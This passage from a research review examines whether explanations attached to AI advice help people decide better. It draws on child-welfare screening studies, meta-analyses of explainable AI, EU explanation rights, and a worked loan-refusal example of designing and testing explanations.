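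The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the score, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was faulty, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no explanation of the score, but they did have the caller's account and the county's records on the family, which would often have conflicted with a score that badly misjudged the family.

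A "faulty" score here is one that differed from the model's correct output, which could itself have been a poor guide to what would happen to the child. The study also observed real decisions, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't assign faulty scores at random or find out what each screener was thinking.

Other research on child welfare suggests that staff use such scores selectively. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the Allegheny tool's recommendations differed more by race than the workers' decisions did. Workers therefore departed from the tool in a consistent direction, but a smaller disparity doesn't by itself mean that more of the decisions were right. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers'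 discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. An extreme score gives a caseworker more reason to look at the file again than a middling one does.

### Expertise, checking and fluent wording

Senoner and colleagues tested the value of expertise almost directly by repeating the circuit-board task with people recruited online. They expected the heatmaps to help these recruits less because the recruits knew nothing about the products. The heatmaps raised the recruits' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the Siemens employees, and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. Someone who has never worked in electronics can still compare two pictures at the spot a heatmap marks. Together with the mixed results on dermatologists' experience, this counts against the idea that explanations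 mainly help experts.

Expertise seems to help people question advice without knowing how the system produced it. The sepsis clinicians and the hotline screeners could do this because they had their own evidence about the case and knew how to read it. But people who trust their own judgement also reject good advice. The radiologists who saw only a score overruled more than a quarter of the system's correct predictions.

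Fluent wording explains well why people preferred the written explanations of chest X-rays and followed them too readily. It can't be the only cause, since the radiologists in Senoner's study also followed more wrong advice when given heatmaps, which contain no words.

More of the results fit the idea that explained advice helps more when it is easier to check. The gain was largest when people could check the advice by glancing at a reference picture, and the second melanoma system, which gave dermatologists one characteristic to look for, helped where a longer list had not. The biased model's heatmaps revealed a flaw in its reasoning, but clinicians still had to redo the diagnosis themselves. In the experiments with laypeople, participants also caught more mistakes when explanations made checking easier.

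However, this account comes from comparing studies that also differed in task, system and participants, and none measured how long a check would take. Researchers could test it with the circuit-board task by giving every inspector the same scores and heatmaps but showing only half of them the picture of a faultless board. If the heatmaps helped just as much without the picture, they would be helping mainly by directing attention, and the ease of checking would matter less than it appears to.

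## What the pooled evidence shows

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from an explanation, and they measured success in different ways. A meta-analysis combines many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put their results on one scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual people's scores vary:

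standardised difference = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation.

In the experiment on the fat content of meals, for example, people scored 74% with explanations and 68% with recommendations alone. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) recorded the six-point gain as 0.50 standard deviations in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means the average person in the better group beats about 69% of the other group. With a difference of 0.1, the average person beats about 54%.

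A gain counts for more on this scale when people's scores vary less, so a gain of only five points in an experiment on insulin doses counted as 0.59.

### Explained and unexplained advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
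|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first comparison combines the benefit of the advice with any benefit of the explanation. The second isolates the explanation, and suggests that most of the gain comes from the advice. In the experiments where Schemmer and colleagues compared explained with unexplained advice, the standard deviations were mostly between 5 and 12 points. On that basis, an effect of 0.09 amounts to between half a decision and one decision in every 100. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which helps explain why so many experiments detected no effect.

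Even this small benefit is uncertain. Haag rated the studies with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as unclear assignment to groups or dropping participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Number of studies in the whole analysis | Benefit of explanations over advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 (p = 0.38) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 (p = 0.02) |
| High | 4 | 0.28 (p < 0.01) |

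Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). The figures for the middle group may be unreliable, because Haag gives a p-value of 0.02 but also a confidence interval that includes zero, and the two are inconsistent. The trend still suggests that 0.09 is too high. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, since the interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14.

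Accuracy was also the only outcome Haag pooled, so even a gain of 0.09 wouldn't show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They may have just followed the advice more often.

The earlier analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered only nine articles. They estimated the benefit of explained advice at 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) over no advice and 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) over unexplained advice. Eight of the nine articles are also in Haag's analysis, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect of adding an explanation in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so designers can't assume that the average applies to their own system. Reading the articles individually, they found evidence in three that explanations made people accept more advice. Only one, the experiment on meals, found that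 explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The two analyses use different definitions of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores, such as a statement that the system is 90% sure, while Haag treated a recommendation with a confidence score as unexplained advice. One group of participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues therefore counts as having explanations in Schemmer's analysis but not in Haag's. Haag's definition makes for a harder test of explanations, because a confidence score can already show people which advice to doubt.

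### Kinds of explanation and cognitive fit

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions, which include heatmaps and tables of weights, show what influenced the output. Example-based explanations show similar cases. Counterfactuals describe what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. An example is "if the mole were symmetrical, the system would call it harmless".

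| Kind of explanation | Benefit over advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had a significant benefit, but the evidence doesn't show that they work better than the other two kinds of explanation. The differences between the three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), and the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include benefits larger than 0.11.

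There is no sign here that counterfactuals help people make better decisions, which is a little surprising. Miller argues that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and counterfactuals should suit that well. People may still find them satisfying. This isn't a clean test of Miller's idea, though, because Haag grouped counterfactuals with explanations that list changes that would *not* alter the answer.

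Haag interprets these results using cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey set out in 1991 in an analysis of research comparing graphs with tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the way the information is presented. This is easy when the two match, but otherwise people first have to convert the information into a usable form, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes. For example, a table suits someone who needs the exact sales figure for March, while a graph suits someone who wants to know whether sales are rising.

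The same explanation may therefore suit one task but not another. Heatmaps, for example, helped factory workers find more defects but didn't help radiologists find more lesions. Haag also cites an experiment by Herm on classifying medical images. Explanations of why the system gave a particular answer were associated with less mental effort and better performance than explanations of how the whole model worked or of what would change the answer.

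The theory is plausible, but Haag's analysis doesn't test it, because nobody rated how well each explanation fitted its task. The three kinds of explanation should do about equally well on average if fit matters and each kind fits only some tasks, but also if explanations hardly matter.

The spread of the results is a small reason to doubt that an explanation's fit with its task matters much. Chance would account for only about half the variation among Haag's 68 comparisons of explained with unexplained advice. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, the share beyond chance fell to 15%, and the average benefit barely changed. If fit made a large difference and varied a lot between experiments, the other 63 results would probably vary more. Perhaps the explanations in the five unusual comparisons fitted their tasks exceptionally well or badly. People could check this by rating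 the fit without seeing the results.

### People and AI against the better of the two

An organisation that could let an AI system decide alone needs to know whether people and AI together outperform whichever does better alone. This is a harder test than comparing people with and without AI help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

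AI explanations made no significant difference to either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them. Their evidence on this point is weaker than Haag's because they compared results with and without explanations across experiments that also differed in task, system and participants. Haag mostly compared groups within the same experiment.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than explanations did. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two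 together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If that is right, knowing the task may do more than an explanation to help someone use advice well.

The newest analysis is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies of people working with generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was much the same as in earlier analyses, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. But this time the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

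This may be because language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, often with information about the case that a heatmap lacks. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Unexplained advice is also harder to define for a chatbot, since many of its ordinary answers include reasons. And the comparison is with people working alone, so the larger gain could come from people following a capable system more often.

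### Learning from outcomes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the correct answer after each decision or every so often. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

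Berger and colleagues compared how well people and AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone, and separated the results by whether people received explanations and feedback.

| What people received | Results | Joint performance against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

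Explanations without feedback were clearly associated with worse joint performance. For explanations with feedback, the estimate is positive, but its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, includes zero. The two estimates differ by 0.60, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.94. Among results without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback mattered.

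Feedback could make explanations more useful. Suppose a dermatologist sees a melanoma score and a heatmap for each of 50 moles, and learns each time whether the mole was cancerous. She may notice that the high scores were often wrong when the heatmap highlighted surgical ink. Without feedback, she would have to guess whether the ink mattered.

If explanations work this way, they might improve decisions even if they don't make sense to people at first. They would only need to look different when the advice is wrong, in a way that people can learn to recognise. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, the system highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Even someone who saw nothing odd about highlighted punctuation could learn from feedback to distrust those answers.

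However, the evidence is only a correlation, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The 24 results for explanations with feedback come from just four papers. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues also paid people for correct answers and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Either choice could have improved joint performance, and adding explanations to a confidence score produced no significant improvement. A study can therefore contribute to the positive estimate even if its explanations didn't help.

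Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding one study characteristic from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis each time. The effects were in the same direction in all 12 versions, so it is less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the result. But several together could still explain it, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't report testing payment for correct answers.

An experiment could settle this by giving four groups the same advice, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and then comparing their later decisions, after people had had time to learn. If explanations helped only the people who also got feedback, Berger and colleagues would be right.

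Feedback is often slow or incomplete outside the laboratory. If a dermatologist leaves a mole alone because the system scored it as harmless, she may never find out whether it was.

### What the analyses didn't record

None of these analyses can settle whether an explanation has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. They record whether people got an explanation, and sometimes what kind, but not whether they could understand it or thought it relevant to the decision. The kind of explanation is a poor substitute for that information because explanations of the same kind can differ widely. Highlighted insults in a tweet and a table of numerical weights are both feature attributions, yet most people would find the highlights much easier to understand.

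Haag also left out several of the most informative comparisons to make the studies more alike. The analysis excluded the explanations that people wrote for Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the ingredient lists that participants preferred in the experiment on meals, and the explanations based on named concepts from a study of wild bees. It also excluded random explanations from two studies, on offensive tweets and product sales, that had compared them directly with sensible ones. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of standard XAI methods, but they removed much of the variation in how meaningful the explanations were. Schemmer and colleagues kept the human-written explanations but pooled them with the machine-generated ones, which also hides any difference between the two.

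An average benefit of 0.09 is therefore compatible with different conclusions. Every explanation might help a little, or a fifth of them might make sense to people and help by 0.45 while the rest do nothing (0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09).

Better coding could help separate these possibilities. For each experiment, people similar to the participants could rate whether they understand the explanations and whether the explanations bear on the decision, and researchers could time how long it takes to check the advice. The raters shouldn't know the results or take part in the experiment, because someone who has just followed a piece of advice may rate its explanation more favorably. Nourani and colleagues similarly had other people rate their boxes before the experiment. Analysts would also need to record separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

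If reviewers code each experiment by how clear its explanations are, the experiments with clearer explanations may still differ in other ways. Records of every decision would let researchers compare cases where a person saw a sensible explanation with cases where the same person saw a puzzling one. Berger and colleagues note that few such records are public and call for researchers to share them. Even summary figures can be hard to get. When Haag wrote to researchers for missing standard deviations, eight never replied.

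## How to design explanations that people can use

Explaining advice improves decisions very little on average, but some designs may do much better. The law may require an organisation to explain its advice anyway.

### What designers have to provide

In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips and colleagues say explanations should be both understandable and faithful, and they treat these as separate principles, "Meaningful" and "Explanation Accuracy". A system that is wrong about a patient can still satisfy the accuracy principle if its explanation correctly describes how it reached the wrong answer.

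Phillips and colleagues accept that the two principles can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some readers, while a short, clear one may leave out most of what the system did. For example, a complete list of a melanoma classifier's millions of weights would be accurate, but no dermatologist could learn anything from it. Designers therefore have to decide how much detail each kind of reader needs.

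A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and European judges have had to decide what "meaningful" requires. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. That didn't explain the refusal, and according to an Austrian court it even suggested that she was creditworthy. The court's expert thought the agency should give her its mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same.

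The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges compared the law's wording in different languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information and the Romanian version requires relevant information, while the words used in the English and German versions can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to be relevant as well as understandable.

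The explanation also has to be faithful, because the customer has a right to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Haag's pooled analysis found no sign that such counterfactuals help people make better decisions, but this customer needed an explanation to contest the refusal, not to make a decision. Knowing which fact tipped the result would give her something to dispute. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

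Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions in which an AI system played a part. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, they can ask the organisation that used the system to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists as the Act's general starting date.

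However, the right covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on that classification. The National Law Review reports that those rules will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. A borrower who is refused credit therefore probably can't use Article 86 before then, even though the article already applies. After that date, the Act will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly.

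### Reasons in the recipient's terms

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a model is only as interpretable as its features, the inputs it calculates with. Engineers prepare these inputs to suit the model, for example by rescaling incomes so that their average is zero, or by turning "type of employment" into a row of ones and zeros. A loan officer can't make sense of such inputs, even when the model that uses them is simple.

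Zytek and colleagues want designers to put as much work into converting features back for the reader as engineers put into preparing them for the model. For example, an income of −0.6 becomes €2,400 a month, and the ones and zeros become "self-employed". These conversions lose no information because both versions state the same fact. The researchers base their argument on their experience building real applications, not on a comparison of people's decisions. Chanda and colleagues came closest to testing it, with melanoma systems that gave reasons in dermatologists' terms. Those reasons improved accuracy in one experiment but not measurably in the other.

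An explanation can give too many reasons even if the reader understands each one. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people which of a model's reasons they considered relevant in a small sample of cases. A program used their answers to predict which reasons people would find irrelevant in later cases, and played those down. In one experiment participants gave this input themselves, and in another a panel of similar people gave it.

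Lai and colleagues found that selective explanations could reduce overreliance and improve decisions, though the results were mixed, and part of the benefit came from letting people give their own input. If wrong answers often rest on irrelevant words, overreliance may fall because fading those words lets readers see how little else supports the answer.

But selecting which reasons to show can also hide the most important one. If surgical ink raised a melanoma score, dermatologists would mark the ink as irrelevant to cancer, and the program would learn to play it down in its explanations. The doctor would then see only medically plausible reasons for an inflated score. It would be safer to drop reasons that had little influence and keep any influential reason that the recipient is likely to reject.

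### How true and how complete

Explanations can lose accuracy by leaving things out or by simplifying what remains. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied these separately. They call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does.

Researchers gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender looked for artists that similar listeners liked, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a rule about just one feature. To vary completeness, they added or left out an overview of the process, the system's certainty, and some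 of the similar listeners.

The researchers expected moderate explanations to be the best compromise, but most people who saw them scored near the bottom on understanding the recommender. People who saw the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores. Complete but unsound explanations produced the second-highest average score, and people found them the most worth the effort, but they also received the three lowest trust ratings. One participant couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness, a fair complaint, since the real system used other features too.

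Explanations that were sound but incomplete were among the worst for understanding. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers to simplify each part of an explanation before dropping any, if readers won't tolerate the full version. For a loan, the designer would mention in rough terms that the model considers debts, employment and address, rather than give an exact weight for debts and leave out the address.

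This evidence is thin, with only four or five people in each group. The study also measured how well people understood the recommender, and the experiments on flat prices showed that people who understand a model don't necessarily catch its mistakes. Still, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a sheet listing all its inputs. An explanation should therefore probably state prominently what the system cannot take into account. Otherwise, a dermatologist might assume that a program that sees only a photograph has allowed for the patient's family history.

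### Holding back the advice

Better wording won't help someone who follows the advice without reading the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tests ways to make people think before they accept the advice. In one version, people chose an answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In others, they had to request the advice or wait for it.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found that people followed wrong advice less often this way than with an ordinary explained recommendation, but their performance didn't improve. That can happen if people also become warier of right advice. When most advice is right, even a little more wariness of it can cancel out a large drop in overreliance. Asking for a judgement first therefore makes most sense where following wrong advice is unusually harmful. People also gave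 the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

In 2023, Miller proposed that AI systems give people evidence instead of a recommendation, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The system would point out the most likely options, such as two diseases, and the doctor could ask for evidence for and against each. Miller draws on research suggesting that people making decisions first narrow the options by intuition and then look for pros and cons. His proposal goes further than the two-sided explanations of exam answers, which still came with a recommended answer.

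Kornowicz tested the central part of the idea on 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. A Brier score measured their accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the person did earn more and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)².

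Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommended probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommended probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The planned test found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups (p = 0.154). But the gap between the best and worst groups is about three standard errors, so holding back the recommendation may have done harm. That comparison is one of ten that someone could pick after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

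Evaluative AI is meant to keep people thinking about the case, but there was little sign of that here. When people described how they had made their estimates, those with evaluative AI mentioned an average of 1.6 of the individual's characteristics, the fewest of any group, compared with 3.1 for those without AI help. More than a third of the people with evaluative AI didn't open all the evidence.

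An earlier test by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, had a better outcome. People used six features to sort houses into low, medium and high prices, with evidence on screen from the start. They made better decisions than people who received recommendations, and took no longer.

One problem with Kornowicz's version is that the "evidence" was the model's feature weights, sorted into those that raised the estimate and those that lowered it. Together, these weights determine the recommended probability, so people who saw only the weights had to add up the bars by eye to work out a number the system could have given them. They also learned no new facts, because they could already see all 20. The doctor in Miller's proposal would want something more like a test result that fits one disease and not the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this easy way of building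 evaluative AI than against the idea itself.

### Explaining why the system is unsure

A designer can keep the recommendation and explain what makes it uncertain. A confidence score shows how much doubt there is, but not where it comes from. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a method that finds passages where a claim and its sources agree or conflict, then has a language model explain how these passages affect its certainty. Human raters found these explanations more helpful and informative than those from ordinary prompting.

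*Show me the evidence* tested the same method on decisions. 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Each time, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, another saw reasons for its verdict, and the rest saw a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty score. Everyone could open the two source documents.

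| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened every source document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People found both kinds of reasons more helpful than the bare sentence, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used the verdicts (p = 0.164). The raters' approval in the earlier work therefore didn't lead to better decisions. The explanations may still have been useful, since people who had them opened fewer documents and did about as well.

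The uncertainty explanations were also hard to use. One concerned the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. According to the explanation, the system was less certain that the claim was false because the words "expended to" in a source matched "invested in building" in the claim. That may be faithful to the model, but nobody would give it as a reason for doubt. "The source is discussing badly placed windmills" would be more helpful.

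The certainty scores were confusing too. The system judged the windmill claim "False, with 31% certainty", which a reader could take to mean that the claim is probably true. The researchers had calculated the score from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread, so it wasn't the chance that the verdict was right. A designer could instead check the system's past record and write, for example, "When the system is this unsure, it is right about six times in ten."

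### Rewriting a refused loan

This made-up example combines the methods described so far. A bank's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default and recommends refusal if the chance is above 18%. Its raw explanation for one applicant is a list of contributions, shown here with the meaning of each input.

| Input | Contribution | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| card_util_z | +0.9 | Card balances at 92% of their limits |
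| dti | +0.4 | Debt payments at 43% of income |
| dti_sq | +0.3 | The same figure, squared |
| inq_6m | +0.5 | Four applications for credit in six months |
| area_enc | +0.3 | Past default rate in the applicant's postcode |
| emp_log | −0.4 | Nine years in the same job |

The model starts every applicant at −3.4 and adds the contributions, which gives this applicant a score *s* of −1.4. It then converts the score into a probability:

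chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 20%.

The loan officer needs the last column of the table instead of the first. Most of these translations are safe, but "past default rate in the applicant's postcode" should not become "local economic conditions". That would sound more respectable, but the model has no data on the local economy, only on how often previous borrowers from the area failed to repay.

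The designer can then merge the two lines about debt payments into one contribution of +0.7. This loses nothing, because the model adds contributions together. Merging the postcode and the job under "stability" would also be correct arithmetic, but the result would be −0.1, and neither reason would seem to matter.

Next, the designer might keep only the three largest reasons, which are the card balances, the debt payments and the applications for credit. This step could reduce the explanation's faithfulness the most, because it leaves out the postcode. The postcode counted against the applicant less than any other negative factor, but without it the model would estimate her chance of default at 15% and recommend approval. It is also the reason the officer and the applicant are most likely to object to.

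The explanation could also include a counterfactual for the applicant, which is that the model would have recommended approval if her card balances had been below about 84% of their limits. This holds only if everything else stays the same. If she took out another loan to pay off the cards, her debt payments and number of applications would change too. Paying off some of the balance also wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to repay the loan.

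Finally, the officer needs something to check, such as the dates of the four credit applications. Comparing them with the credit file takes a minute or two. If the model counts each application separately, each adds 0.125. Removing a duplicate would lower the estimate to just under 18% and change the recommendation.

The explanation for the officer might then read:

> The model puts the chance of default at 20%, and the bank's limit is 18%. Card balances at 92% of their limits, debt payments at 43% of income and four recent credit applications raise the estimate most. Nine years in the same job lowers it. The applicant's postcode raises the estimate from 15% to 20%. You could check the dates of the four applications against the credit file. If one is a duplicate, the model would recommend approval.

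A language model could write this paragraph from the table, but it might add a plausible claim that isn't in the model being explained, such as that the applicant seems to be in financial difficulty. Someone should be able to trace every statement in the final text to a line of the table or a calculation from it.

### Testing the result

The rewritten explanation looks better than the table, but participants in several experiments also liked explanations that didn't help them. The bank should therefore test it on loan officers, who are the people who will use it. It could randomly assign them to five groups:

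| What the group sees | What comparing it with the group above reveals |
|---|---|
| The application only | – |
| The advice and the estimated chance of default | Whether the advice helps |
| The same, with a placebic explanation | Whether having something to read changes decisions |
| The same advice, with the raw table | Whether the content of the explanation matters |
| The same advice, with the rewritten explanation | Whether the rewriting helps |

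The placebic explanation should be as long as the rewritten one. Otherwise, officers might slow down or become more trusting just because there is more text.

The cases need known answers, which are hard to get for loans because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could use past loans it approved and plant errors, such as duplicate applications, in some of them. It should also include ordinary mistakes, where the data are correct but the model is wrong, because planted errors may be much easier to find.

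Good systems make few mistakes, so the test needs more wrong advice than officers would see at work. The bank should then score right and wrong advice separately and recalculate the results for the system's real accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, where half the verdicts were wrong, people made the right choice 69.6% of the time with reasons for uncertainty, 68.7% with no reasons and 68.3% with reasons for the verdict. If 90% of the verdicts had been right and people had behaved the same way, the order would have reversed, to 71.1%, 72.0% and 74.5%. (These differences could all be due to chance, but they show how the share of wrong advice can decide which design appears to win.)

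The test also has to be large. Suppose officers follow 60% of the wrong advice with the raw table, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. It would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group if all the decisions were independent. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the bank would need more. If each officer received five wrong recommendations and the correlation between one officer's decisions were 0.2, each group would need about 140 officers.

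Ratings are still worth collecting, because officers may ignore a tool they dislike. But before the bank chooses an explanation, it needs to know whether the one officers prefer leads them to follow more wrong advice. It should also record how long officers take and whether they open the credit file, since an explanation meant to make checking easier has failed if nobody checks. The bank could also run a longer trial in which some officers get feedback on outcomes, in case explanations help only after practice.

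### Can AI models stand in for people?

Five groups of 140 would require 700 loan officers, more than most banks could spare. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried using AI models in place of human participants. They adapted five earlier human studies into prompts for 14 models and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

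They argue that models can rank explanations correctly even if their scores differ from people's, just as two inaccurate thermometers can both show which room is warmer. This works as long as the difference between a thermometer's errors in the two rooms is smaller than the difference in temperature. But the differences between explanations are often tiny, so a small error by the AI models could reverse the order.

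To test reliance on advice, Kenny and colleagues used the income task from Chen and colleagues' experiment, which compared no AI help, feature weights and similar past cases. All 14 models' rankings of these conditions had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random order would reach 0.5 half the time. All 14 reaching it by luck would still be surprising if the models were independent, but they probably learned from much of the same text. The human ranking is also uncertain because it came from only 26 people.

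Models may also be poor substitutes for people because they lack the habits that make explanations fail. People guessing ages from faces spent less than six seconds on each face, including any time spent on the heatmap. An AI model processes the whole explanation every time, so testing with one can't show that a busy loan officer would skip the last two sentences. A model may also be able to do the task without advice. Kenny and colleagues left a text-classification task out of their main results because the models did so well on it unaided.

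Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside human tests, starting with about 100 runs per explanation and using several versions of each prompt. They found the rankings most reliable when the explanations were of clearly different types. A bank could therefore use models to choose between a table, a counterfactual and a set of similar past cases, but it would probably need to test two wordings of the same paragraph with loan officers.
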